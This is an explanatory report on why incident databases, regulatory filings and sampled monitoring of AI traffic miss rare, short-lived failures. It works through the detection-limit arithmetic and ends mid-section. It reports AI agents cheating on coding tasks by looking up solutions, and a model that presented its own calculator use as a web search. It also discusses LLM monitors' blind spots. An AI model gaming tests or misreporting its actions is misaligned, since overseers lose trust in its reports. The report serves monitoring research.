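# Detection limits of AI incident reporting for rare and short-lived failures

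## What it means for an incident record to have a detection limit

AI incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. These accounts come from journalists, users, regulators and the companies that run the systems, and they cover only some of what goes wrong. The detection limit of a reporting system is the smallest number of failures that it would register with a stated probability, here 95%. Chemists use the same term for the smallest amount of a substance that an instrument can reliably tell from none. An empty incident record, like a blank chemical reading, means "less than the limit", which may be thousands of failures.

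Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day. An update introduces a fault that causes 1 conversation in 100,000 to fail, and three days later another update happens to remove it. That makes 100 failures a day and 300 in all, out of 30 million conversations. Whether those 300 failures leave any trace depends on who was keeping records and what they recorded.

### Failures, faults, incidents and records

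The terms "failure" and "fault" come from reliability engineering. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. This includes cases where the system met its specification but the specification was inadequate. The definition is useful for chatbots because nobody can fully specify what a chatbot should say. A fault is the underlying cause of a failure, and it may lie dormant for a long time. The example has one fault and 300 failures. A failure counts whether or not anyone notices it, so a user who believed a spoiled answer has still had one.

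An incident is a narrower category than a failure. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue that anyone can contribute to, covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that a chatbot's wrong answer on which nobody relied is usually a product error, not an incident. So all 300 failures could be real without any of them being an incident. Other definitions differ. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm and near misses, and distinguish them from the hazard that made them possible. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

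Incident records do not map neatly onto failures, so a count of records is a poor count of failures. AIID editors attach every news article about one event to a single incident entry. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives one record to a malware campaign regardless of how many victims it had. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. The detection limit concerns whether at least one record exists, which can be answered even when records are merged.

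### Who keeps the records

Public databases draw mostly on the news. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, wrote that the AIID held 6,173 reports in May 2026, all reviewed by humans. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Some of the OECD monitor's larger total is double counting, because it uses language models to sort clusters of news articles and may split one event in two if the articles appear more than four days apart.

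Mandatory reports go to authorities. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these duties as narrow and note that neither state law requires public disclosure. The 300 spoiled conversations would fall below all of these thresholds unless one of them caused serious harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has an older and much broader requirement for self-driving cars, under which companies that test them on public roads must report collisions within 10 days.

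Of these sources, only developers' own monitoring starts from the traffic itself. Sidhu and colleagues describe its usual layers as fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower checks on what the classifiers flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. This monitoring still misses a lot. They cite a finding that humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a higher figure. In 19 of 36 public incidents with verifiable sources, no monitoring alert fired, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. That sample probably overstates the problem, since an incident that an alert stops early is less likely to become public. Developers also tend to keep what they find in-house, where outsiders cannot analyse it, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

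### Rare and short-lived are different things

A failure is rare when it has a low rate per use. A fault is short-lived when it is present only briefly, though it may cause failures very often while it lasts. Hardware engineers classify faults by duration. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024) distinguishes transient faults, which soon disappear, from intermittent ones, which vanish and come back, and permanent ones, which stay until someone repairs the component. These categories don't describe how often failures occur while the fault is active, or whether anyone notices a failure, which *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016) treats as a separate property.

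Here are three faults in the same assistant. Each produces 300 failures.

| Failure rate | How long the fault lasts | Conversations in that time | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 300 days | 3 billion | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 days | 30 million | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43 minutes | 300,000 | 300 |

Patience helps with the 300-day fault. Anyone who keeps watching sees more conversations, and sooner or later more failures. It does nothing for the 43-minute one: once that fault has gone, waiting brings in late reports of old failures and no new failures to report. (A weekly test would most likely miss it altogether, a problem with arithmetic of its own.)

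### How many records to expect

The number of records to expect is a product:

expected records = λ × E × c × F(t)

The failure rate, λ, is the number of failures per conversation. Exposure, E, is the number of conversations in which a failure could have occurred. Their product is the number of failures, which is 300 in the example. The capture probability, c, is the chance that a failure ever leaves a record, however late. It accounts for every stage between the user's screen and the database at which an event can be lost. Completeness, F(t), is the share of eventual records that exist t days after the failures.

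Suppose c is 1%. Then 300 failures should in the end leave 3 records. If only a fifth of them exist after a month, the expected number at that point is 0.6. (For a three-day fault a single t is close enough. For a fault that lasts 300 days, F has to be averaged over the days, because the first failures have had far longer to surface than the last.)

The number of incidents recorded depends on both how many failures occur and the probability of capturing each one, so the count alone doesn't reveal either. Three records are consistent with 300 failures at a capture probability of 1% or 3,000 failures at 0.1%. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw incident counts conflate how readily people report, how widely a system is used and how often it does harm per use. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that AIID entries on autonomous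 vehicles stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while entries per mile driven fell. They take this as a sign that wider deployment, rather than rising risk, accounts for the number of incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and declining press interest in minor robotaxi collisions would have produced the same curve.

The same factors matter in medicine. When a trial has found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection was (c), and how many patients the trial followed and for how long (E).

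### The chance of no record at all

If 300 failures each independently have a 1% chance of leaving a record, the expected number of records is 3, but the actual number can be higher or lower. Each failure has a 99% chance of leaving no record, so the chance that all 300 leave none is 0.99^300, or 4.9%.

There is a shortcut. When many events each have a small and independent chance of being counted, the total follows the Poisson distribution, which needs only one input, the expected number μ. It gives the chance of exactly k records as μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!, where e is about 2.718. For k = 0 everything but the middle term becomes 1, and so

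chance of no record = e^(−expected records)

With 3 expected records, the approximate chance of an empty record is 5.0%, close to the exact figure. With the 0.6 expected after a month, it is 55%.

The detection limit follows in two lines. A 95% chance of at least one record means a 5% chance of none, so e^(−n × c) = 0.05, where n is the number of failures and enough time has passed for F(t) to reach 1. Taking logarithms, n × c = 3.0, and therefore

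n ≈ 3 / c

| Capture probability c | Failures needed for a 95% chance of a record | Time the example's fault would have to last | Chance that 300 failures leave a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 7 hours | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 300 | 3 days | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 days | 26% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 days | 3% |

The running example sits exactly on the limit at c = 1%. For a reader who looks earlier, the limit is 3 / (c × F(t)), which is 1,500 failures when a fifth of the records exist. The 95% is a convention: an even chance of a record takes only 0.7 / c failures, and a 99% chance takes 4.6 / c. All of this supposes that a single record is enough to raise suspicion. Where alarms and complaints also arrive on days with no fault, one more means little and the limit goes up. (The same 3 turns up in medicine's "rule of three", which runs the argument backwards, from an empty record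 to an upper bound on the rate.)

A recording rate of 0.01% is probably not too pessimistic for a news-based database. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024. The AIID held two matching incidents for that year. That is less than one record per million such conversations, and at that rate the detection limit is over 3 million failures. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbot, and most of those conversations led to no harm that an editor could have documented, but the gap is still very large.

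Autonomous vehicles show what a small expected number looks like in practice. Abraham and colleagues found 75 such incidents in the AIID over 128 months, or 0.59 a month. A Poisson distribution with that mean leaves 56% of months empty, and the actual share was 57%. The cars were having collisions all the while. From January 2019 onward the California DMV received at least one collision report every month, while the AIID was empty for 54% of the months in the overlap. (The paper counts 85 months in a period that holds 74, so the 54% is approximate.)

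### When failures do not surface one by one

The 3/c limit assumes that failures are recorded independently of one another, but often they aren't. The limit becomes unreliable when the same conditions determine whether all the failures are recorded. Unequal chances of being recorded are not a problem by themselves. If capture is independent and the average chance is still c, they make an empty record slightly less likely.

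A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Abraham and colleagues found variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their monthly data, so they abandoned the Poisson. For the vehicles, that ratio can only describe counts of news reports, because no month had more than four incidents. News reports cluster because one story prompts the next. Failures from a single fault probably cluster more like news reports than like separate incidents, because they share a cause and occur within the same few days. If records of the 300 failures followed a negative binomial distribution, the usual substitute for the Poisson, with a variance 12 times the mean, there would be a 51% chance of having no records when 3 were expected. The detection limit at c = 1% would rise from 300 failures to about 1,300.

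The chance of having no records can be even higher if recording depends on a single event. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that somebody's screenshot spreads, other users recognise the problem, and 5% of failures are recorded. Otherwise, nobody connects the failures and none are recorded. The average capture probability is still 1% and the expected number of records is still 3, but the chance of having no records is 80%. Ten thousand times as many failures would leave it at 80%, unless the extra failures also made the screenshot more likely to spread.

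Shared luck of this kind can come from where a system is used. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies tell their investors, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers reports of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, notes that developers inside companies may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality. If the example's fault were in a tool used only by one bank's staff, a single confidentiality clause could keep all 300 failures out of every public database.

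## How failures are lost before they reach a public record

So far the capture probability, c, has been a single assumed number, 1% in the running example. It is really the product of several probabilities, because a failure has to get past one obstacle after another to reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues list six:

1. Detection: the failure does harm, and somebody is in a position to see it.
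2. Attribution: somebody recognises AI as the cause.
3. Recording: a record of the harm comes into being and survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: a database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits that database's definition of an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues give no percentages for these stages, so the ones here are illustrative. If half of the failures that reach each stage get past it, half remain after detection, a quarter after attribution, an eighth after recording, and 1.6% after the last stage.

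| Share that gets past each stage | Share that gets past all six (c) | Records to expect from 300 failures | Failures needed for a 95% chance of a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 159 | 4 |
| 70% | 12% | 35 | 24 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4.7 | about 190 |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.2 | about 4,100 |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 0.0003 | about 3 million |

The rate in the bottom row is close to the AIID's estimated recording rate for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Six stages that each lose nine in ten failures are enough to produce a rate that low, even if no single stage blocks everything.

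Because the rates at each stage multiply, even a complete fix to one stage would bring only a modest gain. If a new law raised disclosure to 100% and the other five stages stayed at 50%, c would rise from 1.6% to 3.1%, and the detection limit would fall from about 190 failures to about 95.

### Failures that nobody notices, or that somebody else gets the blame for

Ordinary software monitoring measures whether a system responds, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error. A fluent answer with a wrong figure passes all three checks. This is probably much of the reason no alert fired in 19 of the 36 public incidents mentioned earlier. *Evaluation Blindness* calls such incidents "silent". None of the four incidents caused by overloaded or broken infrastructure was silent, and the typical one took about two hours to detect. But 8 of the 13 incidents involving safety or legal compliance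 were silent, as were 4 of the 10 that arose in the connection between a model and the software around it.

The median detection time for the 36 incidents was 72 hours, as long as the fault in the example lasts. Some took far longer. In March 2023, developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API noticed that it was following instructions differently. No monitoring alert had fired, and the forum posts that revealed the change came about 168 hours after it began, four days after a three-day fault would have ended.

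The count of 19 silent incidents out of 36 is not a reliable estimate of the overall rate. One independent researcher labelled all the incidents. A second annotator agreed with her on 20 out of 20, but had only the definitions of the failure types, so the agreement covers the type of failure and not whether an alert fired. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation itself, a class that is silent by definition. Without that class, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources are mostly court papers, regulatory files and press reports, which favour severe cases. They also include the inquiry into Horizon, a British Post Office accounting system from 1999 that few people would call AI. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 37% and 68%.

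This sample is far from random. It has too few incidents that an alert stopped early, but it also lacks every failure that nobody noticed, which lowers the share of silent failures. The 36 cases do support the more modest claim that monitoring often misses failures that later prove serious enough to reach a court or a newspaper.

Horizon, whether or not it counts as AI, illustrates how failures are lost at the attribution stage. The discrepancies in branch accounts were visible for years, but auditors took the software's figures as correct, and more than 700 of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches were wrongfully prosecuted. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one refusal, so the pattern is visible only in aggregate. No single applicant has the money to pursue it,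 and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

Chatbot users at least know that an answer came from an AI, but they cannot tell whether a fault caused it. In the running example, the 300 spoiled conversations are scattered among 30 million. Each affected user sees only one odd answer, and chatbots also give odd answers when there is no specific fault.

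### Records that stay private

A failure that somebody has noticed and traced to AI can still be lost if there is no lasting record of it. Some settings, such as courts, produce a record automatically. When a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented, the inventions became part of the court record, and the judge described them in a sanctions opinion. A tribunal found Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. Both errors were ordinary, and plenty of people must have received an invented reference or a wrong refund rule from a chatbot and closed the window. In some systems, no record exists even for someone who looks for one. *Evaluation Blindness* includes the missing log, where the operator kept no trace of what the model decided, among the compliance failures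 it describes.

Even when a failure is recorded, whoever holds the record often has little reason to publish it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports required by the EU AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. They also mention terrorism-related incidents, which governments keep quiet for national security reasons. Attackers who deliberately misuse AI do not announce themselves, and nobody reports the attacks that fail.

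American companies with shares on a US exchange must disclose some of their troubles in the annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether known AI incidents appear in these filings. They took a copy of the AIID from 27 July 2026 and kept the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 or later. For 307 of these, they could match a developer or operator to one of 21 listed US companies, and they searched that company's filings for the 12 months after each incident.

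Four of the 307 incidents were identifiable in a filing. For three more, a filing described a direct legal consequence without identifying the incident. That makes 7, or 2.3% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.6%). In another 278 cases, the filings contained general language about AI risk, but the language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of those. Chincholikar and Chawla found nothing related for the remaining 22.

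Companies mostly disclosed incidents in filings because of money or the law. Zillow, the property website, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. Severity made no detectable difference (2 of the 42 severe incidents appeared), but with seven disclosures in total, only a very large difference would have been detectable. A search of six months of filings found 3 incidents. Extending it to twelve months raised the total to 7, and extending it to twenty-four months found no more, although the most recent incidents had not yet had that long to appear.

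Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in the sample. Of the 254 incidents at the five companies with the most, 3 reached a filing, compared with 4 of the 53 at the other sixteen. One plausible reason is that a loss that matters to a smaller company's investors is negligible at Alphabet. The match also left out 243 incidents at private companies and another 400 where the organisation was too hard to identify.

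This does not mean the companies broke any rules. US securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's bad answer rarely qualifies. The 2.3% figure is also not an estimate of c, because Chincholikar and Chawla started from incidents that had already passed all six stages and checked whether a second record repeated the first. They did not search for incidents that appear in filings but not in the AIID, so they cannot say how often a failure first becomes public in a filing.

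*Whose Risks Count* has a similar figure from a larger set. Of 1,901 incidents drawn from three databases, the companies involved reported fewer than 2% in their own filings. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had not disclosed beforehand and did not disclose in its next report. The gap depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. (The AIID is one of the three databases, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

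### How the databases find their entries

The AIID depends on a small number of attentive readers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932, or about 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most contributors submit articles about incidents that they come across in their reading, though some also set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to follow news in other languages. Human editors then decide what counts as a discrete incident. Chincholikar and Chawla's copy of the database from July 2026 held 1,597 incidents.

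The OECD's monitor starts from a much broader set of articles. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about AI-related events, harmful or not, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. The monitor has recorded more than 9,000 incidents this way.

The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, but news about a single incident seldom fits into it. If a newspaper reports a death on a Monday, a magazine returns to it two weeks later, and the family's lawsuit makes the news the following spring, those three articles can become three incidents. The monitor also picks up articles about a pattern rather than an event. Both problems raised the count when Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 77 matching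 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed the articles about patterns and merged the duplicates. For 2024, the count fell from eight entries to one. *Whose Risks Count* cleaned the whole monitor in a similar way and attributed 6,129 incidents to it, though some of the reduction comes from crediting events to another database that also held them.

An event that no newspaper covered gets no entry, however long the window is, so duplicates cannot recover it. But duplicates do distort the formula for the chance of an empty record if someone uses the expected number of entries instead of the expected number of events. Suppose that every captured event produces three entries, and that a fault of a certain size leaves three entries on average. Treating those entries as separate events gives a chance of an empty database of e^(−3), or 5%. The fault actually leaves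 one captured event on average, so the chance is e^(−1), or 37%.

The number of entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can also understate the number of failures, because one entry may cover a great many. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025, and their software estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the estimated instances. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

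Both databases rely on press reports, so their coverage changes with what interests the press. Abraham and colleagues tried to measure this for deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people. When Google searches for "deepfake" rose by one standard deviation, AIID incidents rose by 88%, after controlling for time and the availability of deepfake software. Chance could explain this result (p = 0.121), but if the effect is real, the same deepfake is much more likely to be recorded in a month when people are talking about deepfakes.

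The last stage, scope, applies to reports rather than single failures, and disclosure and capture largely do too. In the running example, an editor who decides that one spoiled conversation is a product error rather than an incident has in effect decided the same for all 300.

### A check against California's collision reports

Most AI failures have no second count to compare with news reports. Self-driving cars in California are an exception because companies must report collisions to the DMV. This requirement, backed by penalties, keeps failures from being lost at most of the six stages. A collision is hard to miss, the company knows that the car was driving itself, and the law requires the company to record the collision and submit the report.

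Abraham and colleagues compared the DMV's reports with the AIID's entries on autonomous vehicles, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025.

| | AIID, from the news | California DMV, mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Entries per month | 0 to 4 | 0 to 22 |
| Months with no entry | 54% | none |
| Lasting shifts in the monthly level | 3 | 5 |

The two series are only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. Either series therefore accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other. To test whether delay explained the mismatch, Abraham and colleagues fitted a model of it and also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, 0.199, came with the AIID two months behind. No shift gave a statistically significant result, so delay cannot be the main reason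 for the mismatch.

They then sorted the months of each series into phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "endemic", to see whether someone with only the AIID would at least identify the right phase. The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the AIID had no entries in 46 of the months while the DMV had entries in every month, so the labels for those 46 could not match. In the other 39 months, the labels matched in 13, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which is a little better but still poor.

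In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road, and the company suspended its operations. In the DMV's reports, Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. The AIID recorded slightly more autonomous-vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because press coverage had surged. The increase was well within what chance could produce, but a reader of the AIID could not have told that Cruise's cars were off the road.

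The comparison also contains errors. Abraham and colleagues count 85 months in a period that has 74. If all 46 empty months fall within those 74, the AIID was empty for 62% of the period. If the eleven surplus months are blanks that the analysis added at one end, it was empty for 35 of 74 months, or 47%. Abraham and colleagues also give the DMV's monthly range as 0 to 22 while stating that every month from January 2019 onward had at least one collision, and both cannot be true of the same months. The correlations and the kappa are best treated as approximate. Eleven months are still too few to explain the gap between the two sources, since the DMV file contains 793 collision reports and the AIID has 75 incidents since 2014.

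From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID gained 39 such incidents, or 0.8 a month, while the DMV received about 11 reports a month over the longer period. Dividing the first rate by the second would put c at about 8%, but the two rates cover different periods.

But the two records do not cover the same things. The AIID's set comes from several jurisdictions, the DMV's from California alone. The AIID's set includes Teslas on Autopilot, which a human driver is supposed to supervise and which Abraham and colleagues themselves do not regard as autonomous. Some entries are not collisions at all. One concerns the Waze navigation app and a wildfire, another the claims that Tesla made for its software. Without matching the entries one by one, nobody can say how many of the 39 are also in the DMV's file. Removing those that could not be there would push the 8% down. Entries that bundle several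 collisions would push it up. (Proper ways of estimating c from two overlapping lists exist, but they need exactly this matching.)

Abraham and colleagues read the AIID's entries instead of counting them. After setting aside the Tesla cases and the few small trials outside California, they could identify Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. An informed reader can use a sparse record like this to work out who is operating where, but can learn very little from it about how often things go wrong.

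### Which failures get through

Mengesha and colleagues rank failures by how likely they are to end up in a database. Sudden, dramatic and novel failures are the most likely, especially if AI is clearly to blame and the victim is an English-speaking consumer with the means to complain. Their examples are a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. The middle group is failures that someone can detect and record but that then meet resistance, such as algorithmic bias that a lawsuit or academic survey reveals. Slow, diffuse harms to people with little voice are the least likely to be recorded.

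These advantages compound across stages, just as the losses do. Suppose that one failure in ten is dramatic and gets past each stage 90% of the time, while the other nine are dull and get past it about 46% of the time. The average over all failures is still 50% at every stage, but 53% of the dramatic failures reach the database and only 0.9% of the dull ones do. The overall c is 6%, compared with the 1.6% obtained by multiplying the averages. Dramatic failures make up a tenth of all failures but 87% of the records. A 95% chance of at least one record requires four dramatic failures or about 335 dull ones. A database can therefore hold many records and still be nearly useless for detecting a fault like the one in the running example.

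Low harm makes a failure less likely to be reported or recorded at nearly every stage. A user who lost nothing has little reason to complain, a journalist has no story, nobody sues, and an editor who does hear of the failure may rule it out of scope.

A short-lived fault is easily missed when each of its failures is minor. Severe failures can enter the record however brief they are: a crash lasts seconds, and one appalling answer can spread across the internet the same evening. But if an update removes a minor fault before a user complains, support staff who try the same question get a correct answer, and so does a reporter, so they naturally attribute the first answer to chance or to the user. Lawsuits and later research are unlikely to record the fault either, because a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a loss, and a researcher who tests the system a few months later will find it working.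 A persistent fault with equally minor failures can still be reproduced.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident databases are the wrong instrument for harms that are too diffuse, private or personal for anyone to report. They recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. In the running example, the developer's log of the 30 million conversations would help, if the developer kept one and somebody reads enough of it.

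## Finding rare failures by inspecting a share of the traffic

Nobody can read 30 million conversations, so a developer usually takes a random sample. A classifier scores each conversation in the sample. The classifier is often a language model with written instructions on what counts as a failure. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and decide which are real failures.

OpenAI samples ChatGPT traffic in much this way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew user messages uniformly at random and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. Before a release, the new model answers messages that users sent to its predecessor. After the release, the same graders check the answers the new model gives to users.

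### The chance of catching at least one

The sampling rate, s, is the share of traffic that the developer inspects. Sensitivity, q, is the chance that an inspected failure gets recognised. A single failure therefore has a chance of s × q of coming to light, and k failures should produce k × s × q detections on average. The Poisson shortcut then gives

chance of at least one detection = 1 − e^(−k × s × q)

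Suppose the developer in the running example inspects 0.1% of its traffic with a sensitivity of 80%. The 300 failures should produce 300 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.24 detections on average, and the chance of at least one detection is 21%. To raise that chance to 95%, k × s × q has to reach 3, which requires a sampling rate of 1.25%.

| Sampling rate | Conversations inspected in three days | Expected detections | Chance of at least one | Failures needed for a 95% chance |
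|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | 0.024 | 2% | 37,500 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 0.24 | 21% | 3,750 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 2.4 | 91% | 375 |
| 1.25% | 375,000 | 3 | 95% | 300 |

For a given failure rate, what counts is the number of conversations inspected and not their share of the traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the case of 100,000 samples, which have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%. The fault in the example is three times rarer. The same 100,000 samples would have a 63% chance of containing one of its failures, and a 55% chance of a detection at 80% sensitivity. A small service has to inspect a larger share of its traffic than a large one to find a fault with the same failure rate. (Where traffic is small enough, a developer can inspect nearly all of it, as OpenAI does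 internally.)

One detection is seldom enough to establish that a new kind of misbehaviour exists. Williams and colleagues published what amounts to a detection limit for GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 sampled items. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves each kind a 0.5% chance of being missed. The lowest rate that meets these conditions is 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, at which the sample should contain 20 occurrences on average. A 95% chance of at least one occurrence requires an expected 3, and a 95% chance of at least ten requires an expected 15.7. Allowing for up to ten new kinds raises the requirement to 20.

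The fault in the example, at 1 in 100,000, is below this limit. If it lasted for the whole of OpenAI's two-week measurement window, 700,000 items would contain 7 of its failures on average and would have a 17% chance of containing ten. Since it lasts three days, the average is about 1.5, and the chance of ten is a few in a million. (Sampling evenly over two weeks dilutes a short fault. When the checks take place matters as well, and has its own arithmetic.)

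The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. The strength of that result depends on the assumption that the audit would notice any misbehaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is one case from an earlier model, GPT-5.1, which used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The audit would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release, but Williams and colleagues describe the behaviour as relatively common, so the case is weak evidence that the audit would catch rare misbehaviour.

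OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a lower detection limit of 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that rare would turn up three or four times in 700,000 items. That may be enough for a rough measurement when the graders already know what to look for, but it is too few for an audit that needs ten examples. OpenAI also warns that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of a million, and the formula gives a chance of about 10%.

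### Conversations that never enter the sample

Conversations that the developer is not allowed to inspect, or does not inspect, have a sampling rate of zero. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies' software uses the models, the coding tool Codex, and anything with a file attached. Anthropic Insights, a 2026 pilot that shared grouped results about Claude's use with outside partners, similarly excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic's staff checked every group of results by hand for privacy and safety before a partner saw it.

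These restrictions protect users but also raise the detection limit. If only 40% of the failures in the example occur in conversations that the developer may inspect, the expected number of detections drops from 0.24 to about 0.1, and the chance of detecting at least one failure drops from 21% to 9%. A fault that affects only business customers cannot appear in such a sample.

Gaps can also be accidental. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 outside contractors had access to Claude under a setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged messages, so no flagged messages reached a reviewer. The raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the human side of the exchanges. That method is suited to finding people with bad intentions but would do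 little to find faults in the model's answers.

### True flags among false ones

A classifier also flags conversations in which nothing went wrong. If it flags 0.1% of these, the 30,000 inspected conversations produce 30 false flags and an expected 0.24 true ones, so about 1 flag in 126 is real.

Sampling 1.25% of the traffic produces 3 true flags and about 375 false ones. Inspecting more traffic doesn't improve this ratio, because it depends on the failure rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. For half of the flags to be true, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate to 8 in a million.

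Reviewers can easily miss a correctly flagged failure. If the team has time to review only 10 of the 30 flags, the chance of a detection falls from 21% to 8%. A reviewer who opens the right conversation may still take the failure for an ordinary mistake.

A slower second classifier can shorten the queue. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, the 30 false flags fall to 1.5 and overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%, which is a good trade. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, and two language models with similar training may not.

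OpenAI's results suggest that a false-positive rate of 0.1% is pessimistic for a strong model and a well-defined category. Its graders flagged 3.7 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's answers for self-harm content. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, the false-positive rate for that category was no higher than about 0.004%, or roughly one false flag in 30,000 conversations. (Twenty categories produce more false flags than one, of course.)

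The 80% sensitivity may be optimistic. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tested language models as judges on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an AI agent can pass only by cheating. With each judge set to a false-positive rate of 5%, which would mean 1,500 false flags in the example, GPT-4o-mini caught none of the cheating, GPT-4.1 caught 36%, GPT-5.4-nano 71% and GPT-5.4-mini 86%. Adding six examples of cheating to the instructions raised GPT-4.1's detection rate to 44% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's to 58%.

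Sensitivity also depends on the kind of failure, and it can be close to zero for a kind that nobody has thought of. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that had looked up the solution to a coding task in the project's history. The model rated this as a routine step and changed its rating only when they also supplied a report describing the exploit.

Some false positives are found because the people they affect complain. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans and recorded 42,000 overturned bans. When a classifier wrongly flags or misses a conversation in a random sample, the error affects nobody, so no one complains about it. Rereading unflagged conversations is a slow way to find missed failures when only 1 in 100,000 is a failure. Planting known failures in the sample is quicker, but it measures the classifier's sensitivity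 only to the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

### Failures that fall in a few accounts

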